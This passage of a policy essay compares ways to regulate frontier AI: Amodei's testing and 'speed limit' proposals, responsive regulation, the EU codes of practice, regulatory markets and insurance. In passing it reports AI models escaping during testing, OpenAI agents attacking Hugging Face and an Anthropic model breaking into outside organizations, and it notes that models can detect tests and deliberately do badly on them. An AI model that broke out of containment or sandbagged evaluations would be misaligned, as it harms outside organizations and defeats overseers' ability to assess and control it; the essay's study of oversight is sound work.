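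In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, Wheeler (2024) expected licensing to be impractical and to reduce competition. He preferred technical and behavioral standards, with a dedicated regulator to write and enforce them.

Amodei has moved further than Wheeler toward advance approval. In 2025 Anthropic supported disclosure laws, including SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while several technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted it changed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei writes that disclosure was right while the risks were unclear, but that Mythos Preview had made them clear enough for stronger rules. He compares frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe.

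Amodei's June proposal would require qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model. Amodei wanted this power limited to the four dangers, with protections against political favoritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on the proposal. Two days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two models without any such process.

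By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. In November he turned this into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
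2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

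The second principle covers more than the June proposal, which focused on deployment. That is an improvement because OpenAI was testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July when the attack happened, and one was unreleased. A test required only before release could have come too late. Amodei also wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, which the June withdrawal lacked.

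### How a speed limit would work

Amodei suggests that companies could be required to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. For its own models, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January.

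The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI is already helping to build AI. This table shows how many models a company could build in a year if it starts building each one only when it can use the previous one.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

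If each model takes 90 days to develop, Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the company by only 13%. If each takes 10 days, the same wait slows it by 58%, and a 90-day wait slows it by 90%. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow and slows development most when AI systems are improving each other very quickly, which is when people would have the least time to notice a problem.

The table makes the wait look more effective than it would be, because researchers could keep working with the older model. A company could also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly greater capabilities". The version of Mythos Preview that finished twice as many of AISI's simulated attacks was an update of this kind. Inspectors would need to see internal computer use to enforce the rule, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

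### What regulators do not know

Regulators often know less than companies about what a rule will cost and whether it will work. Amodei calls this the Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and it was his reason for opposing detailed rules in 2023 and 2024. According to a Lawfare commentary on his views, many proposed laws also treat AI as one unchanging technology, so their definitions may not fit future models. The 10^26-operation threshold already has this problem, since a developer with better methods may reach the same abilities with less computation.

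The state laws partly address this by letting companies write their own frameworks, which uses the companies' knowledge but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Government testing is better where officials have the skills. AISI, a public body, tested Mythos Preview well enough to find both a real advance and the limits of AISI's own simulations. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

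Waiting until officials know more can also make a technology harder to regulate, a dilemma the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is expensive.

Whether it makes sense to wait for a better rule depends on how long the danger lasts and whether the rule can be changed later. Suppose there is a 1% chance of disaster each year for ten years, and a well-designed rule would remove 80% of that risk while a badly designed one would remove none. A rule written today has a 50% chance of being well designed, and one written in two years has a 90% chance. If nobody can change the rule once it is in place, acting now removes about 4 percentage points of risk over the decade (10 × 0.8 × 0.5), while waiting removes about 5.8 (8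 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the danger lasts only three years, acting now removes 1.2 points and waiting removes 0.7, because most of the danger has passed before the better rule begins. If legislators can act now and replace the rule after two years, they remove about 6.6 points over the decade, more than under either fixed rule.

The example leaves out the harm a bad rule could do before it is revised, which could be large. But it suggests that the dilemma is mainly an argument for rules that are easy to revise. New York's act makes some provision for this. From 2028, the state's new AI office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, including any changes to the act it recommends, and it can add reporting requirements without new legislation. Transparency laws also produce the information that later rules need, which is how Amodei justifies starting with them.

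### Who writes the rules

Companies can capture a law by weakening it before it passes. California's legislature reduced the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York cut back its requirements after pressure from the technology industry. Both changes moved the laws closer to what most of the industry wanted, but neither proves capture. A smaller fine can be a reasonable compromise, and Governor Hochul had a fair point about vague duties.

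A law can also weaken self-governance by replacing liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless company that published both would have faced almost no liability for such harms. By contrast, New York's law preserves people's existing legal rights, although it does not create a new right to sue.

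Leading companies may support strict rules because their rivals would find them harder to follow. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using regulation this way to lock in its dominance. The state laws give it little opportunity to do so, because their heaviest duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Mandatory testing would be a bigger obstacle for newcomers if they had to pay for it and wait months for a result.

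The political scientist Dave Karpf objects more broadly to letting industry leaders shape their own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf points out that bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He argues that an evaluator who works inside Anthropic for a fifth of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but also does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and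 OpenAI.

Karpf was writing in September about evaluators Anthropic had invited in. By November, Amodei wanted the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A legal requirement would answer the objection that a company could end the arrangement whenever it liked, but not the objection about pay, which applies to government inspectors too. New York may have part of the solution, because it charges large developers for the cost of running its AI office. A similar fund could pay evaluators well without letting any company choose them, much as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat.

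Karpf's suspicion is hardest to dismiss when applied to the speed limit. If the law slowed every company equally, the leader would stay ahead, and Anthropic currently has the highest-ranked public model. If it slowed only the most advanced models, rivals could catch up, which would work against Anthropic's interest. Amodei's outline does not specify which kind of limit it would be. Legislators can take a good idea from an interested party, but someone else should write details like this one.

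### Lost benefits and rivals abroad

Regulation can also do harm by delaying useful products. Amodei himself complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to win American or European approval, and he fears that regulators will be unable to handle the number of new medicines AI makes possible. A similar queue for AI models would delay their benefits too. The June withdrawal also did this kind of harm, because any security team using Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software had to do without it for 19 days.

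An essay in City Journal argues that self-regulation is most likely to produce sensible measures, because important technologies always become political and nobody has found a way to calm the anxieties they cause. The events of June partly support this argument, because a political administration used its power in a way nobody outside could check. But the arrangement that month was hardly self-regulation, because the government could step in whenever it chose. A law that covered only the most capable models and set a deadline for officials to decide would limit both delay and political influence.

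The objection about foreign rivals is more serious. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the most capable models could come from developers beyond the reach of American regulators. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, blocks on Chinese use of data centers abroad, and better protection against the theft or copying of American models. These measures could slow rivals, but the American lead is small. In early December the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind the best closed one. If a 90-day wait delayed each new American model by the full 90 days and rivals kept their pace, a single wait would use up nearly all of that lead.

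This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against the other principles. Reporting incidents and giving evaluators access would hardly slow a company down, and protecting models from theft would help it stay ahead.

Any of this would require Congress to pass legislation. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate, because they have seen the consequences of not acting.

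### Where national law stops

Even a federal law would have limited reach abroad, while a pathogen made with a model's help in one country can cause deaths in every other. New York's act covers any frontier model that operates in the state, including foreign ones, but an attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American staff or assets. The EU can keep a company's product off the European market, which is a strong threat to a company that wants European customers but not to one that gives its model away.

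On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The deadline is very ambitious, since governments discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade before agreeing to start drafting rules. Smaller measures have moved faster. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not require either country to give up a lead.

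A global framework would bind companies only where governments wrote it into their own laws and enforced it. Participation by the countries with the most advanced developers would therefore matter far more than the total number of signatories. Even if all those countries agreed tomorrow, people who have already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it.

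## Can voluntary codes work when law stands behind them?

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should be able to combine trust in companies with punishment. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, officials try to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, they send a warning, then impose a fine, then bring criminal charges, and finally suspend or revoke the company's license. When the company reforms, they go back to persuasion.

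Some companies want to obey the rules and others obey only when it is profitable, and officials cannot easily tell them apart. Punishing everyone makes the willing companies resentful and secretive, while persuasion alone lets the others cheat. If officials start gently and get tougher with companies that don't respond, they learn which kind each company is. The threat of punishment also makes persuasion work, because managers listen more carefully to an inspector who could close the plant. INPO, the nuclear operators' own inspectorate, relied on the federal regulator for this threat.

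The penalties in the middle of the pyramid matter too, because an agency that can only shut a company down will rarely do it, and companies know that. In June 2026 the US government was close to this position with frontier AI. It could force a model offline, but it had no published series of smaller penalties to try first.

### When the first failure is a catastrophe

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 companies. Persuasion is enough for 80 of them, another 15 obey only after a fine, and the last five keep offending until the regulator closes them. If each of the 20 companies that ignore persuasion causes one accident before its fine, and the worst five each cause another before they close, starting with persuasion leads to 25 accidents. Strictly inspecting all 100 companies from the start would prevent those accidents but cost $1 million per company, or $100 million in total.

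Starting gently is the better policy if an accident costs less than $4 million. The total damage is $2.5 million at $100,000 per accident, far less than the cost of inspection, but it rises to $250 billion at $10 billion per accident. The threat of a harsher penalty next time also does little to deter a company already bankrupted by its first accident.

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by responding to warning signs before harm occurs. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a system modeled on bank regulation that would begin as a voluntary pilot and later become law. A developer would need stronger safeguards for models that are more capable, act more freely and reach more users. If a test showed that a model had crossed a danger threshold declared in advance, controls would tighten at once.

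The proposal also gives developers credit for testing, weighted by how much access the testers had. An hour with full access to a model's internals counts as much as five hours with only its public interface, though these weights are placeholders. But the paper cites evidence that some models can recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, so a trigger based on tests would miss a danger that a model hid this way.

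### Who writes, who checks and who punishes

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation". Each company would write its own rules, a public agency would approve them or send them back, and breaking the approved rules would be an offense. The company's compliance staff would have to tell the agency if managers overruled them. California's frontier AI law resembles this scheme but has no approval step, so a company there can legally bind itself to a weak framework.

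Other designs divide the work differently.

| Design | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, with an agency's approval | The company's compliance staff, under the agency's supervision | The agency or a court |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, after consulting industry and others | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission, for breaches of the AI Act |
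| EU code on disinformation, since July 2025 | Platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and others | Auditors whom each large platform hires | The European Commission, for breaches of the Digital Services Act |
| Regulatory market | Private regulators with government licenses | The private regulators, which the government audits | The private regulators; the government can revoke their licenses |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, within limits set by law | Insurers | Insurers, through higher prices or refusal of cover |

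### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts led the drafting and received more than 1,600 written submissions. They published the code in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

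Companies can choose whether to sign the code and can withdraw at any time, but they must obey the Act either way. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the European Commission concentrates on checking that it follows the code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

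This arrangement answers one objection to voluntary promises, which is that a company can drop them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own safety framework in April 2025, but in Europe the Act still requires makers of the most advanced models to address "harmful manipulation". *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release from July 2026, lists it as a large-scale risk, along with cyber offense and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

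However, the code leaves companies a good deal of freedom. Its safety chapter requires them to define which risks they consider acceptable and to justify their choice, but it sets no common limit. The AI Office can challenge a weak limit only if it has the expertise to recognize one.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission says the code adds no obligations.

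Meta refused to sign the European code but later signed the White House accord, which nobody can enforce, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the code but not the accord. So whether a company signs one document is a poor guide to whether it will sign another. Meta's refusal matters less than it would under a purely voluntary code, because Meta has to obey the Act anyway.

### Enforcement since August 2026

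The Commission promised not to penalize signatories that were still putting the code into practice during the first year, until August 2, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24. The office expected developers to have signed the code already or to be following its chapters in some other way.

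The most important test soon came from two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organizations. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

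The AI Office then moved up the pyramid one step at a time. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

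Even if the investigations open in December, they will start about five months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That delay is reasonable for an incident that did limited damage, since the companies need a chance to explain themselves, but it would be much too long if a model were about to help someone release a pathogen. The Commission can restrict a model on the European market, but it has not yet shown how quickly it would do so.

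It may also lack jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, any promise in the code about testing has no law behind it, because the code cannot extend the Act.

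The AI Office is small for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff as enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter to EU leaders, Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use every penalty available, up to removing a model from the market.

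### The EU code on disinformation

The EU has a longer record with online disinformation. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a voluntary code, promising, among other things, to close fake accounts and label political advertisements. The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly, that it lacked common measures of success, and that outsiders could not get enough data to check the results. The Brennan Center later found much the same faults in the Munich accord on deepfakes.

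A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 128 specific measures, including some on malicious deepfakes. That year the EU also adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to society, including to elections. They must pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The code became part of this system on July 1, 2025, so the audits now cover how well signatories keep their promises under it.

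The law helped most with companies that left the code. Twitter, now X, withdrew in May 2023 but remained subject to the Act. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and denying researchers access to data. Officials did not have to decide whether any post was true to find these violations.

But legal backing also made some companies promise less. In January 2025, when the code was about to gain legal weight, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Platforms also choose their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly when factories in Gujarat used it. It is also hard to tell how much good the code has done, because nobody has a good measure of how much false material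 people would have seen without it.

A separate code for AI-generated content now explains how to follow the labeling rules in Article 50 of the AI Act. More than 180 organizations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This is a broad response, but people who make deceptive fakes have no reason to sign.

### Regulatory markets

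In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* summarizes the idea. The government decides what results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk. Private regulators compete for AI companies' business by finding good ways to achieve those results, and the government audits the regulators. Competition should reward regulators that keep up with the technology and don't waste their clients' time.

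The scheme could also reward regulators that are merely lenient, so it depends on whether the government can spot them. It can where failures are common. Suppose one regulator lets its clients run a 10% risk of a data leak each year and another allows 30%. With 50 clients each, officials would expect about 5 leaks a year from the first group and 15 from the second, and would soon notice the difference.

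Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge a private regulator by outcomes alone. If a lenient regulator's clients together run a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none will occur in ten years, and the regulator will appear to have done well. The government would have to judge it in other ways, such as repeating some of its tests or planting flaws to see whether it finds them. Officials would then need much of the expertise they had hoped to buy from private firms.

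### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for a company's accident has its own reason to watch that company closely. It can inspect safety practices, charge careful companies less and refuse to cover reckless ones. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else will pay. Trout argues that insurance makes the public safer only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

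Insurance could lead the company in the earlier example to spend more on safety. With only $20 billion to lose, it stops spending when its risk of a catastrophe has fallen to 5%. If the law makes it buy $100 billion of cover, and the premium equals the expected payout, it will reduce the risk to 1% to keep the premium down. If the premium stays the same however careful the company is, the insurance gives it no reason to spend anything on safety.

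Compulsory insurance has to cover more than the company could already lose. In this model, a $100 billion policy would not change the incentives of a company with $1 trillion at stake, and no insurer could pay for $10 trillion of damage. Compulsory insurance is therefore a better remedy for smaller developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause (the judgment-proof problem) than for society-wide catastrophes.

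Trout is more optimistic, because insurers can also correct overconfidence and the pressure to cut corners in a race. He expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those. He doubts that a suitable market will form without government help, and opposes a broad requirement that any cheap policy could satisfy. He recommends a requirement with these features:

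- It covers catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and leaves routine ones alone.
- It encourages developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together.
- It bars a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else.

A single insurer would not have to underprice the risk to compete for customers. Such underpricing is a common reason insurers fail as regulators. Trout also thinks the scheme works better if the developer is liable regardless of fault, because the insurer then gains more from preventing accidents than from arguing about blame. He works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the paper. Critics cite cases in which insurers encouraged clients to complete checklists or hide information instead of becoming safer.

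### Checks that need an outsider

Of the 20 ways of governing models in use that *Beyond Training* examines, it concludes that industry cannot run three alone:

- A sealed part of a chip signs a statement of which model it is running.
- A mathematical proof shows that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model.
- The hardware issues a certificate for each output.

All three need a trusted outside verifier, which the paper's definition of self-regulation excludes. The conclusion therefore depends partly on that definition, since companies could set up an independent certifier.

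A national law would not make all three checks available either. The paper rates the proofs and the certificates as useless to a national regulator for now, because nobody has built versions ready for use. It predicts that signed statements from sealed chips will be available in two or three years and would be most valuable in an international agreement, where countries could set up a verifier they all trust.

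In the paper's comparison, cloud companies that host other developers' models could use ten measures as main controls, compared with seven under national law and one under self-regulation. These companies can identify customers, limit their use and cut them off, and can make these controls a condition of service. A law could require them to do so, but it would not help with downloaded models.

### Which instrument fits which use

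The best policy tool depends mostly on how bad the first failure could be. The case for strict advance rules on biological and chemical weapons rests on how many people a single success could kill. It does not require proof that AI has already made amateurs dangerous, which the 2025 laboratory trial did not find. If future trials showed that laboratory skill remained a strong barrier even with the best models, rules on DNA suppliers might be enough. Cheap drones need different controls, such as limits on explosives, because their builders can use small models and legal parts.

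For cyberattacks, the exception is a discovery like the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. The law should require companies to report such discoveries to the government immediately and confidentially, because waiting for a company to ignore a warning could expose everyone who relies on the broken method.

| Use of AI | Best-fitting instrument | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
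| Biological and chemical weapons | Mandatory tests before a frontier model's release or wide internal use, with a legal power to block it; compulsory screening of DNA orders | One success could kill very many people, so penalties afterwards come too late. Screening can also stop people who use downloaded models. |
| Cyberattacks | A code on containment and access that experts update often; legal duties to report near misses; penalties that rise if a company does not improve; insurance for harm to outsiders | Methods change within months, and defenders need access to strong models. Most failures so far have been small enough to learn from, but only if officials hear about them. |
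| Fabricated evidence | A code for platforms and AI companies under a law that requires labels, data for researchers and independent audits; existing laws against fraud and defamation | The damage builds slowly and is probably reversible, so there is time to persuade before punishing. Officials can enforce these duties without deciding what is true. |
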